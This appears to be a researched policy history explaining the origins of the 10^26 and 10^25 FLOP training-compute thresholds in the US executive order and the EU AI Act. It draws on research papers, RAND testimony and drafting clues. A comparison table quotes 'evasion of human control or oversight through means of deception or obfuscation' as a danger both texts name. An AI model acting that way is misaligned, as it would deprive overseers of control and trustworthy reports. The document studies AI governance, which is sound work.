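# Origins of the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold in US and EU AI policy

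## The two thresholds and the question of their origin

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places some duty on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Two appeared within weeks of each other in late 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, required companies to report to the US government on any model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. In December, EU negotiators agreed on a lower threshold for the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations would count as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer could show otherwise. President Donald Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still used the 10^25 threshold.

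Section 4.2 of the order sets its thresholds without giving reasons for them. EU lawmakers explained in Recital 111 of the Act (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) why they based the threshold on computation, but not why they set it at 10^25. The three main candidates for the origin of the figures lie outside the legal texts: published research on computing power and AI, the influence of particular advisers, and officials' need for a threshold they could administer.

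### Operations, totals and speeds

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit a large body of data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication in this process, performed on numbers that the computer stores as significant digits and an exponent. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

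The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten. A model exactly at the EU threshold therefore used a tenth of the computation that triggered the US duty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain two ways of working out the total. (The Commission is the EU's executive, and it enforces this part of the Act.) For a typical large language model, a developer can use

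C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, in the training text. The six arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter while the network computes a prediction, and about four more while it works out the correction. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. That comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

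The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieve.

H is a speed, measured in operations per second, and C is a total number of operations. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can mean either operations per second or the plural of FLOP. The US order sets its threshold for models as a total, 10^26 operations, and its threshold for computing clusters as a speed, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that theoretical maximum speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At half the maximum, the rate the Commission assumes in its worked examples, it would need about 23 days. A much slower cluster could reach the same total over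 a longer period.

The total depends partly on which computation is counted. The EU lawmakers included all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines leave out safety testing and failed experiments, and allow an error of 30 percent either way. Section 4.2 of the order has no comparable rules, but it counts integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so the units of the two thresholds are close but not identical.

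Developers have generally made models more capable by making them larger and training them on more data, even without changing the underlying methods. Both changes increase the number of operations used in training, so training compute combines them in one figure. The European Commission calls that figure an imperfect proxy for capability. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

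### The US order

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can demand information from industry. Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order's definition of that term sets no compute threshold. It covers models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

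A company planning its next model could hardly tell from this definition whether the model would qualify. Section 4.2(b) filled the gap with figures. Until the Secretary defined technical conditions, the duty would apply to:

- any model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train;
- any model that took more than 10^23 such operations and learned primarily from biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences;
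- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, and how it protected the training process and the model weights (the trained parameters) against theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to obtain a licence or other permission before training or releasing a model.

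The 10^26 figure appears again in section 4.2(c), where the Biden Administration told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in malicious hacking. Until the department settled which models those were, a model qualified if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of the kind described above. This provision relied on the president's emergency economic powers, whereas the first relied on the Defense Production Act. The drafters' use of one number for two legal purposes and two somewhat different dangers suggests, though it doesn't prove, that they chose it as a general marker for "very large model" and did not calculate it for either danger.

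Both uses of the number were temporary. The Secretary was to replace the conditions in section 4.2(b) and then "update [them] as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

### The EU AI Act

The Act attaches its heavier duties to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

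The Act's duties go well beyond reporting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure, and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing.

Providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming clear that the model will. The provider may include arguments that "exceptionally" this model poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because in its view such a model still carries the risks that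 the safeguards are meant to manage. The US order had no such procedure, so a model over its threshold was subject to reporting regardless of its capabilities.

The Commission can also reach below the line. Annex XIII, in the text that the Council of the EU holds (the Council represents the member governments), lists seven criteria for designating a model that falls short of 10^25:

- the number of parameters;
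- the quality or size of the data set;
- the amount of training compute, or an indication of it from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it has;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
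- the number of registered end-users.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep up with advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation adopted under powers granted in the main law. Recital 111 calls the figure an "initial threshold" and describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

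### Four choices inside each threshold

Each law combines four decisions: to use training compute as the measure, to set the threshold at a particular number, to attach a particular duty to it, and to provide a particular way of changing the threshold. Different people may have made these decisions at different times and for different reasons.

US and EU policymakers had other options. The US order's drafters could have relied on parameter count alone, since it was already in their definition, and EU lawmakers could have chosen from the other six criteria in Annex XIII. Either group could have picked a number that wasn't a power of ten, and could have imposed a lighter duty or one as heavy as a licence.

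The metric, the number, the duty and the procedure for changing the number can have different origins. For example, a research group might publish a proposal to license every model above some amount of compute. Officials might then adopt the idea of counting operations, reject licensing, and take their number from an engineer in another department. The research group would be the source of the metric, but not of the number or the duty. The two laws also need to be compared part by part. They use the same metric, but their numbers differ by a factor of ten, their duties differ considerably more, and they have different rules on who may change the number and how. The order came first by more than a month, so the Europeans could have borrowed from it, but a claim that they did has to specify what they borrowed.

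### Three explanations, and what would count as evidence

The argument for a research origin is that officials seldom invent technical measures from nothing. On this account, the idea of a compute threshold, and perhaps the number, came from compute governance, the field of research and policy that treats chips and training compute as a point of oversight. The best evidence would be a government document from the drafting period that cites a particular paper, or a draft that reproduces the paper's wording. A paper published before the order with the same proposal would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that influence was possible. The drafters may never have read it, or they and the researchers may have drawn separately on the same public estimates of how much compute the largest models had used.

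The number may also have come from a few advisers with technical knowledge, inside government or close to it, who supplied it in a meeting or a memo that never became public. This is plausible because few officials in 2023 could have judged on their own whether 10^25 or 10^26 was the more sensible figure. The evidence for it would be first-hand accounts from people who took part, especially accounts that agree with one another and with documents from the time. A job in the right office shows only that someone was near the decision. Claims of credit need checking against other witnesses, and so do accusations from opponents of the policy, who may want to show that an interest group wrote it.

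According to the administrative explanation, officials needed a test that companies could apply before a model existed and that a department could check without judging what the model might do. Reasons that officials gave at the time would support this account, as would features of the rules that make sense mainly as conveniences. It is probably the best of the three explanations for why there is a threshold at all, but it doesn't explain the particular number well, because a threshold of 10^27 would have been just as easy to administer as one of 10^26.

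The explanations are compatible. Research could have supplied the metric and an adviser the number, and officials were receptive to both because they needed something workable.

Matching numbers need particular caution as evidence of borrowing, because thresholds of this kind tend to be whole powers of ten. Suppose a drafter in 2023 would have considered only 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. Two people choosing independently and without preference would agree one time in four. If a borrower always copies the number exactly, a match then multiplies the odds of borrowing over independent choice by four. But people do have preferences, and if independent drafters tend to choose the power of ten just above the largest existing models, they might agree more than half the time. A match would then less than double the odds. Unusual details are stronger evidence. Two drafters would be much less likely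 to arrive independently at the requirement of 100 gigabits per second or the separate threshold for biological data, so an earlier document containing either in the same form would be a strong sign of a connection.

Two policies can use the same compute threshold without one having taken it from the other. The order's threshold for biological models is 10^23, and in 2025 the European Commission adopted the same figure as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. According to its published derivation, the Commission started from a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters, estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size, and found values between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. It also disclosed that it had changed the figure after a public consultation, because it had decided that some of its earlier examples were academic models that didn't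 represent the market.

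## What published research and proposals said before October 2023

Researchers were recommending that AI be governed through computer hardware more than five years before the US order. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Hwang (2018) argued that studies of AI's effects on society had largely ignored chips. He wrote that software and data are hard to control, while chip production is centralised and easier to monitor. He had in mind export controls, industrial policy and technical standards for chips. These tools apply to chips and the companies that make or buy them, regardless of how much computation was used to train a particular model.

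Hwang also warned that controlling hardware might become less effective. Methods that let a machine learn from a few examples, or reuse what it learned on another task, could reduce the need for computing power, and worry about access to chips might push researchers to develop them. The same concern recurs in the compute proposals of 2023.

### Measuring the total

Both laws count the total computation used to train one model. OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (2018) used the same measure. Amodei and Hernandez wrote the post, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They chose this measure over the speed of a single chip and the capacity of the largest data centre because they thought it was "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". They estimated that the total had doubled every 3.4 months in the largest training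 runs since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold.

"AI and Compute" estimated training compute in two ways, both of which the European Commission included in its 2025 guidelines. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the first estimate was based on hardware use. Two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, ran for about five and a half days at an assumed third of that peak, which gives about 5 × 10^17 operations. Counting the operations in the network itself gave about 4.7 × 10^17. The two methods did not always agree this closely, and the paper aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly affects a trend that covers a factor of 300,000, but it would matter a great deal to a company near a legal threshold.

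OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, but did not propose a threshold. Its reason was that some kinds of AI work were becoming too expensive for universities.

From 2022 the research group Epoch took over much of this measurement. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute had doubled about every six months in the deep learning era, a slower pace than OpenAI had found. Epoch also kept a public database of estimates for individual models. The database contained no regulatory threshold either, but by 2023 anyone who wanted to set one could look up roughly how much compute the largest known models had used.

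### Checking what companies report

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) designed a system for checking whether companies follow government rules on training compute. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Software built into each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The company would keep a record of the training run that produced those weights, and governments would track who owned the chips. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and check each snapshot against the company's records.

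Shavit defined a large-scale training run as one that uses more than H operations, but did not set a value for H. His proposed system would work with rules ranging from reporting requirements to outright bans. It would reliably detect only runs of at least twice H, because a snapshot from the first H operations looks the same as one from a permitted run that stopped there.

The number 10^25 does appear in the paper, as an example of a scale at which inspection looks practical. Shavit imagined a world with ten million chips, each able to perform about 2.6 × 10^20 operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations that finished in 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them, or one in every 7,800. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run would have a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip would therefore carry evidence with probability q ≈ 0.00012.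 To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need a sample of

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. For p = 0.9 this is about 19,000 chips a month, and Shavit's own figure is 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job takes about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The required sample shrinks in proportion as the run grows, so by the same arithmetic about 23 inspectors could police runs of 10^26.

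Shavit took the 10^25 FLOP figure from a projection of the compute needed to train a 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and did not present it as the point at which models become dangerous. He wrote that legislators should choose thresholds according to the capabilities that result, but that researchers could not yet reliably predict those capabilities from compute. His paper, one of the most detailed technical papers on enforcing a compute threshold, came out seven months before the order and listed a principled method for setting thresholds as a problem for future work.

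Some of this research circulated among specialists well before publication. Shavit cites concurrent work by Girish Sastry and others on what makes compute useful for governing AI, apparently an early form of their paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper describes compute as detectable, excludable (governments can deny people access to it) and quantifiable, with a highly concentrated supply chain. It was published in February 2024, too late to have influenced the order, though drafts or conversations could have.

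### Proposals of spring 2023

The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 made AI regulation a pressing political subject, and within weeks influential people were publishing lists of policies governments might adopt. Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) proposed export controls on models trained with more compute than some threshold, for example "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI risk research, and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares. He presented the ideas as his own opinions, not those of either organisation, and said none of them had originated with him.

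Muehlhauser gave his example in dollars, so converting it into operations requires a price. An estimate published that July put the cost of compute for 10^26 operations at nearly $100 million or more, so $1 billion would have bought around 10^27 operations at most. If the drafters of the order had been following his example, they would probably have chosen a threshold about ten times higher.

Muehlhauser also wanted the government to license large clusters of chips and the development of frontier models, and to require information security and independent safety testing. The order covered the same subjects but imposed only reporting duties. Criticism at the time was aimed at Muehlhauser's stricter demands. In a response that a reader posted under a copy of his list, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that requiring security features on chips looked like a proposal for "a complete surveillance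 society". He asked how strict the licensing and testing rules would be and who would make the decisions, but did not object to compute as a measure.

AI companies endorsed thresholds in May 2023 but did not propose numbers. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority to inspect any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". They were at least as interested in keeping companies and open-source projects below the threshold free of licences and audits. They thanked Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, two colleagues who within weeks co-authored the first detailed research paper to propose 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold.

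Three days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's plan in *Governing AI* (2023). Microsoft wanted a new agency to license highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). The company evidently thought the threshold had yet to be defined. In a version of the plan for India later that year, it offered its specialised knowledge to help the government define one, according to The Northlines, an Indian newspaper.

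### *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, put a figure in operations to the idea. They proposed rules for "frontier AI models", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.)

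The paper has 24 authors. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and many of the others came from universities and think tanks. Four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Shavit, also an author, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. About a third of the authors therefore had ties to companies that such rules might cover. The paper states that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer, and warns that rules informed by industry expertise could be biased towards industry. Its acknowledgements include Muehlhauser.

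They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They argued for regulating early because dangerous capabilities in frontier models can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and copies of a published or stolen model spread quickly. If a regulator has to act before a model exists, the legal definition must be one a company can apply to a model it is only planning.

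In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues describe a "simple approach", which would treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially having sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They like it because it is simple and objective and because developers plan their training compute in advance. Compute is also expensive, so a developer that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply.

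The same appendix also suggests "an initial blanket exemption" for models trained with fewer than "(say)" 10^26 FLOP, to spare developers whose models had no reasonable chance of being dangerous. A footnote estimates the cost of that much compute at nearly $100 million or more, based on public estimates of operations per dollar.

Neither passage explains why the figure should be 10^26, and the cost footnote only describes a consequence of it. The closest thing to a reason is in a footnote to the main text, where Anderljung and colleagues suggest looking for potential state-of-the-art models among those trained with a very large amount of compute, "perhaps more than any model that has been trained to date". Citing a chart by Our World in Data, they write that estimates suggested 10^26 would meet this criterion. That supports a minimum for the threshold, but 10^27 would have met the criterion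 too.

Anderljung and colleagues also could not have derived the 10^26 figure from the dangers they were worried about. Their second appendix reviews research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data and compute and its performance. More compute predictably reduces a model's error on its training task, such as predicting the next word. But they call this an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, which can improve suddenly or even get worse. Some researchers had argued that the sudden jumps were an artefact of how people measured performance. Anderljung and colleagues were not persuaded, partly because a pass-or-fail measure is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Whether or not the jumps were an artefact, nobody could calculate how many operations would produce a model able to help design a weapon.

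The exemption also went further than the evidence supported. According to the paper, no deployed model yet appeared to have the dangerous capabilities it described. That was a fair reason to exempt models of similar size, but a weaker reason to exempt models between the largest of 2023 and 10^26 FLOP, because nobody had yet trained one.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of a fixed threshold. First, as algorithms improve, models below the threshold will become more likely to be dangerous. They suggest that the threshold could fall by formula as new models improve on standard benchmarks, much as some dollar amounts in US law follow the consumer price index. Second, a developer could release a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until its total compute exceeded the threshold. As a possible remedy, they suggest minimal requirements on the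 open release of models one or two powers of ten below the threshold, which would mean 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26.

The paper also considers an alternative, regulating only models expected to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This rule would update itself as regulators learned more, but they would have to judge whether each new algorithm or data set made a model riskier, using information that companies might be reluctant to share. The paper describes none of the options as fully satisfying and makes no definite recommendation. Some of its authors would have preferred to define frontier AI by the developer's aim of advancing capabilities. One possible test of that aim was whether a model used more training compute than any deployed model.

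The paper was last revised in November 2023, after the order. The July version already contained the cost estimate and every use of 10^26 described here, so the example was not changed afterwards to match the government's figure.

### Replies to the White House

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on national AI priorities, which let researchers send proposals directly to the president's staff. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that frontier developers "be required to report training runs above a certain threshold". The October 2023 executive order created almost exactly this duty and set the threshold, which GovAI had left unspecified. GovAI also wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of compute.

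On July 20, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, submitted *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), which called a limit on training operations "one straightforward approach" to identifying frontier models. Tim Fist also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the two papers make largely the same argument, including the warning about better algorithms. The response adds that once the government has a threshold for models, it can work out which data centres could perform that many operations within a given time or budget, and keep track of those. The order likewise sets a threshold for models based on total operations and one for computing clusters based on speed.

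Fist and colleagues advised the government to consult the technical experts building the models when developing the thresholds, and to keep the thresholds flexible. They also recommended evaluating individual models, because any technical proxy for capability would have faults. Both replies would have given an official good reasons to choose compute as the metric, but neither recommendation included a number.

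### The wording of the order

The order most closely matches the literature in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Both texts give examples of dangerous capabilities, and three of these examples are very similar.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, as well as radiological and nuclear ones |
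| Cyberattacks | "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The shared phrase "through means of deception", followed by "obfuscation", is much stronger evidence that the order drew on the paper than the shared list of three dangers, which two groups concerned about AI in 2023 could easily have chosen separately. The order's drafters left out a fourth example from the paper, personalised disinformation. Other similarities are weaker evidence. Both texts describe models "trained on broad data", but that phrase comes from a 2021 Stanford report on foundation models, which Anderljung and colleagues quote.

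The most likely explanation is that somebody who worked on the definition had read the paper, or used a text that shared an author or a source with it. This makes it more likely that the number also came from the paper or a related text, but the definition is in section 3 of the order and the number is in section 4.2, and different people may have written them. The order's separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models has no counterpart in the paper, which excluded narrow models of that kind and suggested more targeted rules for them.

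The research organisation RAND had used 10^26 in testimony to Congress about two weeks before the paper appeared, so the paper and the order may both have repeated a number that was already in circulation.

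## The number in testimony to Congress, March to September 2023

Between March and September 2023, witnesses from RAND gave Congress four written statements on AI. The March statement contained no compute threshold. In April the proposed threshold was 10^27 bit operations, and in June and September it was 10^26 operations, the figure that appeared in the executive order at the end of October.

RAND is a non-profit organisation that does much of its research for the US government. Its president, Jason Matheny, wrote the first three statements. He had worked on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, and had directed the agency that funds advanced research for US intelligence. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in all three places, wrote the September statement.

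RAND attaches a notice to testimony of this kind saying that the opinions are the witness's own and that the text is not a research publication. Matheny and Alstott did not have to derive their numbers and did not do so. Matheny's footnotes cite sources for other claims, such as the US lead in AI, but not for the thresholds, which he offered as examples.

### The four statements

On March 8, Jason Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, gave the Senate's homeland security committee eight recommendations. One was to treat the powerful hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, because someone could steal or subvert it, and to consider "tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what it is being used for". Another was to consider creating a regulatory framework for AI. He did not suggest measuring individual training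 runs, and he named no law that would allow the government to track hardware. His position was still close to Hwang's 2018 argument.

Matheny made a much more specific proposal six weeks later. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his April 19 testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, he said the Defense Department could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10^27 bit operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters for a model. He also wanted the department's contracts with cloud companies to require "know your customer" checks, like those banks make, before anyone trained a large model.

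On June 22, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny gave the House science committee the same list with the threshold for training runs changed to 10^26 operations. He left out the Defense Production Act and did not say what legal power the government should use instead. He also argued differently for this committee, writing that the US could lose its lead in AI after a major accident, much as accidents had set back nuclear power, and that oversight would be good for business if it reassured customers.

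Jeff Alstott (2023) kept 10^26 in his September 19 statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, because a model above that threshold would be "several times larger than any AI system made before". If "several" means three to five, he was putting the largest existing model at roughly 2 or 3 × 10^25 operations. He apparently wanted a threshold above every existing model, as a footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested. He cited Matheny's June testimony as the basis for his own.

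| | March 8 | April 19 | June 22 | September 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Matheny | Matheny | Matheny | Alstott |
| Training run | no figure | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Computing cluster | no figure | 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| Trained model | no figure | 100 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | no figure |
| Main duty | tracking of hardware, to be considered | reporting | reporting | reporting of clusters; security and independent assessment for models |
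| Law named | none | Defense Production Act | none | none |

The proposed duties became heavier over the summer. In April and June, Matheny wanted companies to report to the government. In August he called in the Washington Post for a federal regulator to track and license large concentrations of chips, and for a regulator or outside evaluator to review finished models before release (summarised in GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI*, 2023). In September Alstott proposed a similar independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He wanted the government to be able to hold back a model until its developer had dealt with any problems. The order required only reporting, so on this point it was closer to the testimony of April and June than to what RAND's witnesses were asking for by the time Biden signed it.

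### From bit operations to operations

The April and June thresholds look ten times apart, but they describe training runs of about the same size. A count of bit operations multiplies each operation by the number of bits (binary digits) in the numbers it handles. With B for bit operations, C for ordinary operations and b for the number of bits,

C = B / b

Computers can store the same number in more or fewer bits, with more bits giving greater precision. Developers of large models in 2023 mostly trained them with 16-bit numbers, while the newest chips could also train with 8-bit ones. For B = 10^27 this gives:

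| Bits per number | Ordinary operations |
|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

Matheny's June threshold was 60 percent higher than his April one for a developer using 16-bit numbers, and 20 percent lower for a developer using 8-bit numbers. Converted to operations, the April threshold rounds to 10^26 in both cases, taking the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. For 32-bit numbers, it falls about midway between 10^25 and 10^26 on that scale.

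The simplest explanation for the June figure is therefore that somebody at RAND converted the April one and rounded it, perhaps to spare the committee an unfamiliar unit. But Matheny could equally have replaced his own figure with one that researchers were already using. *Frontier AI Regulation* was published two weeks after the June hearing and must have existed in draft for some time before that. Conversion and borrowing would both have led to 10^26, so the number is not evidence for one over the other.

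The change from bit operations to ordinary operations also meant that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which halves a training run's count in bit operations, no longer changed the count. The order and the EU AI Act both count operations regardless of the number of bits, as Matheny did in June.

### What the April unit suggests

Researchers who study training compute almost always count ordinary operations, as OpenAI, Epoch, Shavit and *Frontier AI Regulation* all did. Bit operations were more familiar to people who worked on export controls.

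Under the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation. Chips scoring 4,800 or more could fall under the controls if their connections to other chips were also fast enough. The multiplication lets officials compare chips without first choosing a number format. Nvidia's A100, which the rule covered, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 4,992.

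Anyone who had those ratings to hand would find a training threshold in the same unit convenient. To find out how long 10,000 A100s would need for 10^27 bit operations, one divides the total by the combined rating:

10^27 / (10,000 × 4.992 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^7 seconds

That is about 232 days at full speed, which can be calculated without knowing the model or the number format. Researchers more often start from the model and count ordinary operations. The unit used in April is therefore weak evidence that somebody calculated the figure from the hardware, perhaps somebody who had dealt with chip controls. Matheny also put the reporting proposal in the same numbered recommendation as a call for strong export controls on AI chips.

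The clue is weak, however. The rating method was public, and in the same month Muehlhauser's list of policy ideas, published by Open Philanthropy, also used the October 2022 controls as an example of where to draw a line for tracking chips. A careful engineer might instead have chosen bit operations to treat training runs in different number formats equally. Given the jobs they had held, Matheny and Alstott probably knew the unit, but that doesn't show who did the calculation.

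### Three thresholds of different strictness

Matheny's example thresholds don't fit together as well as they should if one person had derived them all from a single picture of a dangerous model.

The chips in Shavit's inspection example allow a comparison of the chip and operation thresholds. Each chip performs 2.6 × 10^20 operations a day, so a cluster of 1,000 would need about 385 days to reach 10^26 operations, or about 240 days to reach the 16-bit equivalent of Matheny's April figure. Few developers would want to wait that long, so the chip threshold would have covered many clusters too small for the training runs Matheny was worried about. A cluster of 10,000 chips, the figure Alstott used in September, would reach 10^26 operations in about 38 days. Either someone had brought the two thresholds roughly into line by then, or Alstott wanted to bother fewer cluster owners.

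The threshold for trained models was lower still. Shavit projected that a version of Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters would take 10^25 operations. In models of that kind, developers increase the training text in proportion to the parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A model with 100 billion parameters would then take about

(100 / 280)² × 10^25 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 operations,

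which is about an eightieth of the June threshold for training runs. Under Matheny's proposal, a company that trained such a model would have had to report the model without having to report the training.

The three figures look more like separate round numbers, each plausible for its purpose, than the results of a single calculation. There may have been good reasons for this, since counting chips gives early warning and a low parameter threshold catches models trained in pieces to stay under the compute limit. The order's drafters kept the thresholds for training runs and clusters but measured clusters by speed instead of chip count. They used parameters only in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

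### An unsigned proposal with the same figures

The April figures also appear in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned proposal posted online, whose origin and recipients are unknown. It suggests a licence for anyone gathering more than 1,000 advanced chips, another for training runs above 10^27 bit operations, and a review of finished models, with 100 billion parameters as a possible trigger. It cites a paper from April 2023 and mentions a "recent" request for comment that the Commerce Department issued that month, so it was finished in April or later. The work may predate Matheny's testimony, or its figures may come from him.

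A sentence near the beginning of the proposal connects it with RAND. The sentence is a warning that AI will hasten the design and spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". In September, Alstott gave the same list in the same sequence, in almost identical words. Two people are unlikely to have written that sentence independently. More likely, Alstott or someone who helped with his testimony contributed to the proposal or worked from it, or both texts draw on a third. None of these explanations would show that anyone drafting the order received the proposal.

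Matheny did not explain the April figure, but the proposal does. It describes 10^27 bit operations as "just beyond the current frontier" and puts their cost at more than $10 million. This fits Alstott's September description of existing models, by which the 16-bit equivalent was two or three times the compute of the largest. The proposal's wording also helps rule out another meaning of the unit. Some engineers count bit operations by multiplying the lengths of both numbers, so one 16-bit multiplication counts as 256. By that count, 10^27 bit operations would be only about 4 × 10^24 ordinary ones, well below the frontier.

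The unsigned proposal was also more precise than Matheny about the law. It cited 50 USC 4555, the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, as a basis for tracking chips and perhaps training runs, and called this "a novel, though credible, use of the authorities". The order names the Act but no particular section. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the order relied mainly on section 4555, partly because its demand for "information, reports, or records" mirrors the section's wording. The paper also divided the subject into AI Hardware, AI Creation and AI Proliferation, the proposal's three headings, so at least the scheme, and possibly the proposal itself, had evidently circulated among policy researchers by July 2024.

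### How much of the order was already before Congress

By the end of June 2023, members of Congress had received in writing the main elements of the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order: a training compute threshold of 10^26, a duty to report, and the Defense Production Act as the legal basis. When Biden signed the order, the legal basis had been public for more than six months and the number for more than four. This is good evidence that officials did not invent the combination in October.

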